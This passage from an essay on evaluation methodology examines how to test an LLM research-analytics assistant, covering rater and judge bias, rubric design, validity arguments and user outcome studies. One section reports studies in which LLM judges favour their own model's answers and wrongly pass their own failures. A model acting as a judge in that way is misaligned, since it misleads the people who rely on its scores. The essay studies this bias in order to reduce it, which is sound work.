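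The most direct remedy is to hire raters from outside the company who have no stake in the result. They should score all the answers if possible, because a small sample can reliably reveal only a large bias. If the difference between the in-house and outside experts' gaps has a standard deviation of 1 point across questions, a check on 20 questions can reliably detect a bias only if it is at least 0.63 points, almost twice the whole coverage gap. For this reason, Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against validating unblinded assessments on a blinded subsample. Correcting an LLM judge's scores against the in-house experts' doesn't help, since the corrected scores would contain the experts' bias.

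The count of critical errors is less open to evaluator bias. Ly and colleagues checked for these errors themselves and don't mention hiding which system was which, but judging whether a system retrieved any data leaves little room for opinion.

### What "Method A" and "Method B" could hide

Ly and colleagues deserve credit for hiding the systems' names and showing the answers in identical format. Many reports give less detail about blinding. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that all 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings reported blinding the assessors, but five didn't explain how they maintained the blinding.

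Ly and colleagues don't say whether "Method A" meant the same system on every question. If it did, the experts could have formed an opinion of each method. A rater who has seen Method B return no data three times may read its next answer more suspiciously and notice a fault they would have missed in an answer labelled Method A. Earlier answers could then affect later scores, even if the rater never learns which method is the company's new product.

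The evaluator can easily fix this by drawing the labels at random for each question, so that Method A might be AnalyticsGPT on one question and the baseline on the next. Giving each of the 168 answers its own number and shuffling them all is better still, because the two answers to a question would then rarely appear together.

Relabelling the answers can't hide a recognisable style. AnalyticsGPT often fetches unrequested supporting data, and the experts knew the products around it. A table of recent publications that the user hadn't asked for might have been enough to identify it. A chart might also have identified it, unless the evaluators removed charts when they put the answers in an identical format.

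One way to check whether raters could identify the new tool is to ask them, after they finish scoring, to guess which answer in each pair came from it. If the labels were reassigned for each question, a rater with no idea would get about 42 of 84 right, and 52 or more would be significant at the 5% level. If the labels never changed, the test would be useless, because one lucky guess about Method A would make all 84 guesses right.

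Raters may correctly guess which answer came from the new tool because they assume the better one did, so a high rate of correct guesses doesn't prove bias. Neither does a larger gap on the questions where they guessed correctly, because raters who guess this way are right when the tool's answer is better. The evaluator should therefore ask raters what gave the tool away. "It always adds a co-author table" is a sign that blinding failed, but a rater who says "it had the right university" may have guessed from the answer's quality.

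Labels can also influence LLM judges. Chae, Kim and colleagues (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026) had ten language models score sets of story ideas on a 7-point scale. The prompt described each set either as the judge's "own selection" or as the work of another language model, and the description was false half the time. Describing a set as the judge's own raised its average score by 0.43 points, equivalent to about 0.29 on a 1–5 scale. When they repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility, so the direction of the bias can depend on the criterion.

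To test whether a phrase such as "our new assistant" affects a judge, an evaluator can have the judge score the same answers again with the descriptions swapped. Any consistent change in the scores must come from the descriptions, because nothing else is different. In the real evaluation, the judge's prompt shouldn't describe where the answers came from.

### Criteria that suit the tool

A rubric can favour one system even if every rater applies it perfectly. If the true gap is the difference in how well the two systems meet users' needs, a flaw in the criteria adds to the differential bias just as a rater's error does.

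Developers know what their tool does well and may unintentionally design a rubric that favors those strengths. The AnalyticsGPT rubric may do this by rewarding unrequested material under coverage. Ly and colleagues could estimate the effect of this reward from their existing scores by changing every 5 for coverage to a 4. The coverage gap would shrink by the difference between the two systems' shares of 5s. For example, if 60% of the tool's coverage ratings and 45% of the baseline's were 5s, the gap would fall from 0.34 to 0.19.

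Before scoring starts, someone outside the development team audits the rubric, checking whether a good answer could satisfy each item without working the way the tool does. *NoeVera* (Guha Neogi, Mastorakis et al., 2026) describes an assistant for research on running language models efficiently, which can call a simulator. The paper's rubric audit removed six items that rewarded using tools rather than using evidence correctly. An equivalent item for a research-analytics assistant might require field-weighted citation impact in every answer, even when the question is about publication counts.

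Guha Neogi and colleagues also checked whether their own choices had inflated NoeVera's lead over a general agent with the same simulator. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lead was 0.18 overall, 0.14 on tasks that outside researchers wrote after the developers froze the systems, and 0.16 with a different grader. There were only 15 outside tasks, so the drop from 0.18 to 0.14 could easily be chance, but the lead clearly didn't depend entirely on the developers' tasks or on one grader.

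### Order of presentation

If raters tend to score whichever answer they see first higher, and the tool's answer always comes first, the whole effect becomes differential bias. In general, the bias is

x × (times the tool came first − times it came second) / number of questions

where x is the advantage of coming first. Tossing a coin for each question makes the expected bias zero, but the coin could easily put the tool first 50 times out of 84. The bias would then be x × 16/84, or 0.19x. It is safer to put the tool first on exactly half the questions. With two experts, the evaluator can also give the second expert the opposite order on every question, which cancels the effect within each question if both experts have the same tendency.

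Some LLM judges are much more sensitive than others to the order in which answers appear. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of answers in both orders on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. They excluded two of the judges from part of their analysis because of severe position bias. An evaluator who uses rubric scores can avoid this problem by showing the judge each answer in a separate call. If the judge has to compare answers directly, the evaluator should show it each pair in both orders and count a win only if it picks the same answer both times.

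### Length and formatting

AnalyticsGPT's answers averaged 681 tokens, 9% more than the baseline's 624. Whether this matters depends on how strongly length affects scores. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect for LLM judges. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and the same eight models scored all the answers on five criteria from 0 to 5. Answers twice as long scored 0.59 points higher, after accounting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the list.

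A 9% increase in length is about an eighth of a doubling (log₂(681/624) = 0.126). If the same relationship held for AnalyticsGPT, its extra length would account for 0.126 × 0.59, or about 0.07 points. Ansari and colleagues found a stronger relationship in simulated consultations with patients, up to 1.23 points per doubling. At that rate, the extra length would account for about 0.16 points, less than half the coverage gap, so length alone is unlikely to explain it.

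Some of the bias in these figures may also be real quality, because a longer answer may contain something the user needs. Cao and colleagues found that the preferred answers tended to be wordier in one collection of labelled pairs and less wordy in another. An evaluator therefore cannot apply the same length penalty everywhere.

An evaluator can estimate the gap at equal length by fitting a line to the questions:

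score difference = a + b × log₂(tool's length / baseline's length)

Here b is the change in the score difference each time the tool's answer doubles in length relative to the baseline's, and a is the gap when the two answers are equally long. With b at 0.59, the coverage gap of 0.34 would become 0.34 − 0.07 = 0.27. Publishing both figures is best, because the adjusted gap may be fairer on coherence but the adjustment may remove a real advantage on coverage. Guha Neogi and colleagues adjusted all their scores to a common length of 1,240 words, which changed the scores by less than 0.01 and did not change the ranking of systems.

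Formatting is harder to adjust for because it has no single measure. Chae and colleagues had a model that was not one of the judges rewrite all the research proposals in a uniform style. An evaluator could do the same before experts score coverage and claim validity, as long as someone checks that the rewriting hasn't changed any figures. Experts would still need to score coherence on the original answers, since formatting is part of what that score measures.

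Another approach is to give both systems the same writing instructions. On tasks that required a system to reconsider a recommendation after new evidence, NoeVera scored 0.71 and a general agent 0.46. When Guha Neogi and colleagues gave the agent NoeVera's instructions for writing the final answer, its score rose to 0.63, which cut the gap from 0.25 to 0.08. The instructions included a template for revising decisions, which may have improved the agent's decisions as well as their presentation, so evaluator bias may not explain the whole change. But a reader who saw only the original gap would probably have credited most of it to NoeVera's knowledge base. AnalyticsGPT and its baseline share parts of their writing stage, which limits how much differences in writing can affect the gap between them.

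Judges also differ in how much weight they give to different qualities. When two of Cao and colleagues' judges preferred different answers, they still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of individual attributes. They could agree that one answer was more specific and the other more insightful, but weight those qualities differently. A team that tries several judges and keeps the one that scores its product highest may simply have found one that favors detail. The team should choose its judges before it sees how they score the two systems.

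### Judges that score their own model's answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers written by its own model. A model that gives its own answers the highest scores may have written the best ones, so researchers need an answer key or other judges' scores of the same answers to establish self-preference.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used yes/no items that a program could check, such as whether a text contained no commas or whether code passed a test. They measured how often each judge wrongly passed items that an answer had failed. Judges could be more than 50% more likely to make this mistake with their own answers. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 10% of other models' failed items might wrongly pass more than 15% of its own.

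The effect varied greatly between tasks and judges. On the coding tests, eight of the twelve judges were significantly more likely to pass their own failures than those of unrelated models, and GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely. On the writing instructions, the difference was significant for only two judges. A model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code may misunderstand it in the same way when checking the code, which would explain why objective criteria didn't prevent the bias.

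Pombal and colleagues also tested HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria. There was no answer key, so they used the majority verdict of five models as the standard. They found that self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100, and that it affected items about communication and emergency referrals more than items about accuracy. Some judges, including Llama 4 Maverick, were stricter with their own answers than with other models'.

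Ansari and colleagues compared where each of eight judges ranked its own answer among the eight answers with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The judges didn't know which model had written which answer. When Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with the models' names visible, the bias was 1.15 places, compared with 1.24 when the names were hidden. Hiding the names therefore didn't reduce the bias. The judges were probably responding to something in the answers, such as style or the kinds of evidence used.

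Self-preference affected scores less consistently than rankings. On the 0–5 scale, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other judges did, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own 0.75 points lower, even though it ranked them above 93.7% of their competitors. These differences also reflect how severe each judge is in general. Averaging over all eight judges cancels out severity, because each model judges its own answers once and acts as an outside judge seven times. On average, models scored their own answers 0.17 points higher than the other judges did. Doctors had not yet finished scoring the answers, so the study can't show whether the models overrated their own work or the other judges underrated it.

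Chae and colleagues reached a different conclusion in the unlabeled part of their experiment. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher raw scores. But the average self-preference was 0.003 points on the 7-point scale (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) after they adjusted for selection quality and judge severity and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

The two results are compatible, because Chae and colleagues' judges saw lists of ready-made story ideas, not text written by any of the models. If self-preference works through writing style, this test could not have detected it. Judges also varied a good deal around the average, so a particular judge may still be biased even though the average is near zero. A research-analytics assistant produces prose and tables, so Ansari and colleagues' set-up is the closer match.

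In the AnalyticsGPT evaluation, GPT-4o Mini wrote both systems' final answers and was also one of the four jurors. Any bias toward its own style would have raised both scores about equally, leaving the gap between them largely unchanged. The same applies to any bias toward that style from GPT-4.1 Mini, a juror from the same company.

Self-preference may not cancel out completely if it leads the judge to overlook mistakes. Suppose the tool fails 20% of the items on a checklist and the baseline fails 40%, and the judge wrongly passes 15% of each system's failures. The tool's pass rate rises from 80% to 83% and the baseline's from 60% to 66%, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 17. The baseline gains more because it has more failures to overlook. If this happened with AnalyticsGPT, it made the tool's lead look smaller than it was.

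Self-preference becomes a bigger problem when the two systems run on different models. If a tool built on Claude were compared with a general assistant built on GPT, a judge from either family would make the comparison unfair. Ansari and colleagues found that judges also favoured answers from the other model in their family, so using a different model from the same company may not remove the bias. The best choice is a judge from a third model family.

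If that isn't possible, a jury from several model families helps, though Pombal and colleagues found that it reduces self-preference without removing it. They also found that dropping items on which judges often disagree can reduce the bias. The evaluator should publish the gap for each judge separately, so that readers can see if, for example, the tool leads by 0.4 with a judge from its own family and by 0.1 with each of the others.

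### How large a bias would cancel a gap of 0.34?

An evaluator can rarely measure the differential bias, but it is easy to work out how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. If AnalyticsGPT's true advantage in coverage were zero, the differential bias would have to average 0.34 points across all the ratings. If there were three ratings per answer, as the published statistics suggest, this is the same as scoring 86 of the tool's 252 ratings one point too high. The bias would have to be larger if only some of the raters had it:

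| Raters who favour the tool | Bias needed to cancel the gap |
|---|---|
| Both experts and the jury | 0.34 |
| Both experts | 0.51 |
| One expert | 1.02 |
| The jury | 1.02 |

One biased expert is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole gap, and so is the lenient jury.

A much smaller bias would make the result inconclusive. With a standard deviation of 1 for the score differences, the 95% interval for the coverage gap runs from 0.13 to 0.55. A bias of 0.13 would move the lower end to zero, and evaluators would introduce that much bias by scoring the tool one point too high on about one in eight ratings.

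The next table shows how much of each gap would remain if every rater had the average bias of unblinded assessors in the medical trials (0.23 standard deviations).

| Criterion | Published gap | Bias of 0.23 standard deviations | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Coherence | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Verifiability | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Claim validity | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

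The leads in coverage and claim validity would remain, but neither would be significant with 84 questions. With a bias of 0.40 standard deviations, the top of the range for the medical trials, all four leads would disappear. AnalyticsGPT's experts were at least partially blinded, so their bias was probably smaller than this, unless the labels or the style of the answers revealed which ones came from the tool. If the average bias affected only the experts' scores, the coverage gap would shrink by 0.16 points to 0.18.

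Small biases in the same direction add up. Subtracting the experts' 0.16 and a length effect of 0.07 from the coverage gap of 0.34 would leave 0.11. Other biases, including the jury's leniency near the top of the scale, may have favoured the baseline, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than 0.34. A team that draws fresh labels for each question, balances the order and uses outside raters still can't calculate its remaining bias, but it gives readers good reason to think the bias is well below 0.34.

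## Testing whether higher-scored answers are more useful

Even a statistically significant and unbiased lead on the rubric shows only that an assistant's answers are better by the rubric's criteria. People who buy an assistant want to know whether its users make better decisions or finish sooner. Educational testing faces the same problem when a school uses exam marks to predict job performance. The standard treatment is the argument-based account in Kane's (2013) *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, which holds that validity belongs to a particular use of a score rather than to the test itself. A rubric might therefore be good enough for choosing between two prompts but not for promising customers that they will save time.

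### From a score to a claim about users

Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, divide Kane's argument into four inferences. For an analytics assistant they would be:

| Inference | What has to be true | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The score reflects the quality of the answer | Planted flaws lower the right criterion | Raters give 5s to answers built on the wrong data |
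| Generalization | Other questions and raters would give a similar result | A representative sample of users' questions, scored by several trained raters | The gap disappears with new questions or outside raters |
| Extrapolation | Higher scores go with more correct decisions or less time | Users who receive the higher-scored answer to a question do better on a checkable task | Users do equally well with either answer, or worse because polish hides mistakes |
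| Decision | The system is fit for a stated use | The gains outweigh the harm from the remaining errors | A few unnoticed errors cost more than the time saved |

The claim fails if any one of its inferences fails. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it often gives false alarms and because treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help the patient. The test is still useful for monitoring men who have already had treatment.

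*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies the same account to AI benchmarks. Its procedure is to state the intended claim, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. The main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to measure progress in image recognition. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method, models did 11–14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The paper concludes that ImageNet gives stronger support to claims about which model is better than to claims about how often a model is right. By the same reasoning, "AnalyticsGPT covers questions better than its baseline" is a safer claim than "AnalyticsGPT scores 4.4".

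*The interpretation-use argument* acknowledges that some critics find Kane's approach too flexible to be practical. The approach doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and an evaluator could keep listing assumptions forever. To address this, Cook and Hatala recommend testing the most doubtful assumptions first and requiring more evidence when a wrong decision would do more harm. For research-analytics assistants, the most doubtful inference is usually extrapolation, because evaluators rarely test it.

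The available evidence on whether higher-scored answers are more useful is mixed. Hwang and colleagues compared a benchmark's scores for research reports with experts' overall preferences. The rank correlation was between 0.40 and 0.70 for the average scores of whole systems but only 0.25 for individual reports. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.25 means that the score and the expert ranked about five of every eight pairs of reports in the same order, compared with four by chance. The scores are therefore a better guide to which system experts prefer than to which report they prefer. Even expert preference doesn't establish usefulness, because an expert may prefer a report that leads to a worse decision.

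Models that score well can also do inadequate work. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that language models exceed average human accuracy on many benchmarks. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, none met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

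### What the AnalyticsGPT pilot supports

Ly and colleagues claim that AnalyticsGPT lets research leaders make informed decisions about resources, investments and collaborations, and that early users reached insights markedly faster. They do not report the number of users, any times, or how they made the comparison.

The claim about speed is plausible, since the assistant saves customers a second login. But the rubric scores don't support it, because they compare AnalyticsGPT with the baseline, while the time saving is presumably relative to the old product. The baseline would also have saved users the second login, and its calls to outside services were faster. Even a well-measured time saving would therefore not show that the planning stage or the higher-scored answers had caused it.

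"Time-to-insight" also needs a definition. If timing ends when users feel they have their answer, a user who immediately accepts a wrong figure will record a short time, which would count as a good result. For example, the sustainable energy answer could have led a teacher to conclude in two minutes that an author with below-average citation impact was notable.

Ly and colleagues acknowledge part of the gap in their limitations section. They call for evaluating individual use cases, including how the system fails during user trials, to show how far it supports high-level decisions. In Kane's terms, this would be evidence on extrapolation and decision. Until they have it, the existing evidence would support a narrower claim, that raters gave AnalyticsGPT's answers higher marks for coverage and claim validity and that some pilot users felt they worked faster.

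### When people feel faster than they are

People can feel that an AI tool has saved them time when it has slowed them down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had 16 programmers complete 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The programmers listed the tasks in advance, and the researchers randomly selected the ones on which they could use AI. Afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, when AI had in fact increased it by 19%.

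The measured times came mostly from the programmers' own records of how long each task took, and those records contradicted their overall impression. An evaluator who can't log users' activity will probably learn more by having users note their time after every task than by asking them a question at the end of the pilot.

The 19% slowdown is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took returning programmers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant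 completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

Another weakness of self-reports is that people can work much faster without producing much more value. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times higher. People may spend the time they save on tasks that were not worth doing before. An analyst who now runs fifty comparisons for a report instead of five is much faster per comparison, but the report may be no better.

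Expectations can also affect ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), people completed tasks with a language model and rated its usefulness, ease of use and intelligence, while GPT-5 scored the work they submitted against a rubric. The paper concludes that users' evaluations reflect their expectations more than the model's performance. However, random error in GPT-5's scores would weaken any link between those scores and users' ratings, so the conclusion would be firmer if performance were measured with an answer key.

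### Ratings of search and extraction assistants

Studies closer to research analytics tend to be small and to rely on ratings. Seven medical professionals tried *ClinicalTrialsHub* (2025), which searches trial registries and published papers together. They rated its combined search 4.14 out of 5 and the accuracy of some of the information it extracted 5.0. Six of the seven found at least six relevant studies in its top 30 results, compared with five of the seven using PubMed. A difference of one person is hard to reconcile with such high ratings unless the main benefit was convenience.

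Users also can't rate omissions they don't know about. The questionnaire in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an assistant for literature reviews, covers perceived accuracy, time savings and the risk of missing studies. Reviewers can report how worried they are about missing studies, but someone would have to run a separate search to count them.

The pilot in *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) is a good model of how to report such ratings. The 16 participants who completed the final evaluation gave its clinical assistant a net promoter score (the percentage of users keen to recommend a product minus the percentage unlikely to) of 81.2. The paper also gives a more cautious score of 44.8, which counts the 13 participants who had not completed the evaluation as neutral. Counting all 13 as unlikely to recommend the assistant would have reduced the score to zero. The paper presents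 its results as physicians' perceptions, not as evidence of clinical impact, and states that nobody checked the accuracy of the answers.

Ratings and outcomes sometimes agree. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), clinical research coordinators extracted information from trial protocols with and without AI assistance. With AI they were substantially faster and their work was more accurate and complete (p < 0.05), and most of them called the assistance helpful, easier and preferable to manual work. A pilot that collected only opinions would have led to the right conclusion about this tool, but that doesn't show that opinions would have exposed a bad one. If people like nearly every assistant they try, their ratings will be favorable even when the assistant doesn't improve their work.

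### Designing an outcome study

An outcome study for an analytics assistant would give users realistic tasks with known answers and compare how they do with the assistant and with the product they use now. One of a manageable size might have 24 users and 48 tasks:

1. **Write the tasks from real uses.** Ly and colleagues report that pilot users looked at how much particular research facilities contributed to their institution's performance. A task might ask which of three facilities had the highest average field-weighted citation impact from 2022 to 2024. Some tasks should include words such as "emerging", which AnalyticsGPT tended to drop.
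2. **Check the answers in the database.** One analyst queries the database directly and another repeats the query. Both products should draw on this database, and the analysts should rerun the queries during the study in case the counts change.
3. **Assign products at random.** Each user does twelve tasks, six with each product, in random order. Each task goes to six users, three per product, and nobody sees a task twice. A fast user then contributes equally to both sides.
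4. **Set the tasks and keep every attempt.** Programmers in METR's follow-up proposed their own tasks, so they could hold back the ones they didn't want to do without AI. Here the evaluator chooses the tasks, and any that users abandon stay in the results as failures.
5. **Describe the products neutrally.** Users will recognise the old one, but nobody needs to tell them that the new one is supposed to be better.

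People may improve as they get used to the assistant, or check it less as they come to trust it. Giving everyone a practice session on both products helps with the effect of familiarity, and comparing early tasks with late ones would reveal either trend. Skills learned on one product can also carry over to the other. A team that expects much carry-over could give each user only one product, but it would then need more users. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends designs for such experiments. Trials that gave each user one product or both were eligible for its literature review.

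For each task, the software logs the time from reading the task to submitting an answer. The user also states how likely the answer is to be right, from 0 to 100%, and whether they would send it to a colleague without further checking. An undetected error is a wrong answer that the user would have sent. Here are some invented results:

| Measure | Current product | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 18 minutes | 7 minutes |
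| Correct answers | 80% | 74% |
| Wrong answers the user would have sent | 8% | 14% |
| Wrong answers the user doubted, or no answer | 12% | 12% |
| Average confidence | 82% | 89% |

Users would probably like this assistant because it saves them about 18 hours over 100 tasks, but it also adds six undetected errors. The saving is worthwhile only if an undetected error is, on average, less harmful than losing about three hours. That may be true for a list of possible collaborators, where someone will look at each name anyway, but not for a funding decision. Users' overconfidence helps to explain the errors. Their confidence is 15 points above their accuracy with the assistant, compared with two points with the current product.

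Average scores can also hide errors that affect some groups more than others. Freiesleben and Zezulka include fairness across subgroups among the conditions for basing a decision on a score. If the assistant mixed up researchers who have common names more often than other researchers, it would be unsuitable for judging staff, even with higher overall accuracy.

This design tests the assistant but not the rubric. To find out whether higher-scored answers are more useful, the team can reuse answers that experts have already scored. It randomly gives each user either AnalyticsGPT's stored answer to a question or the baseline's, then asks all of them the same follow-up question with a checkable answer. Comparing two answers to the same question matters because easy questions produce both high scores and correct decisions. If users do better with the higher-scored answer on most questions, that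 directly supports the extrapolation inference. The team can also see which criterion predicts success, and might find that coherence raises users' confidence without raising their accuracy.

### What the study costs

Each user would need about three and a half hours, including an hour of training, or 84 hours for all 24 users. Writing and checking the tasks at 90 minutes each would take another 72 hours. The total of 156 hours is nearly three times the 56 hours that two experts would need to score the 168 answers from AnalyticsGPT and its baseline.

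A study of that size would easily detect a time saving like the one in the example, but not the extra errors. With 144 attempts per product, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in undetected errors only if the rate went from 8% to about 19%. Detecting a rise from 8% to 14% would take about 420 attempts per product, or 70 users, and more if a few tasks caused most of the errors. A small study can therefore show that an assistant is fast without establishing whether it is safe to rely on, so the report should give the interval for undetected errors as prominently as the time saved.

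Recruitment may also become harder once people won't work without AI. METR's latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this problem by giving every participant an AI model. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour results after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The comparison covers a single task and can't show how either group would have done without AI, but a buyer choosing between two assistants may only need to know how they differ.

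### When rubric scores are enough

Many decisions don't justify an outcome study. A developer choosing between two table layouts can rely on coherence scores, because a wrong choice does little harm and is easy to reverse. Scores are also enough to reject a system. For example, if a third of an assistant's links are invented, a team can send it back for repair without first timing users. If an earlier outcome study has shown that rubric scores predict correct decisions for similar users and tasks, a team can use the rubric alone for small updates and repeat the study after a major change, such as a new model.

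A claim that users save time or make better decisions requires measuring their time or decisions. If a team can't run the full study, having a dozen users complete a few tasks with both products, with answers checked against the database, would provide better evidence for or against those claims than another round of scoring. A study that small could detect only large effects, but a time saving large enough to advertise would likely be detectable.
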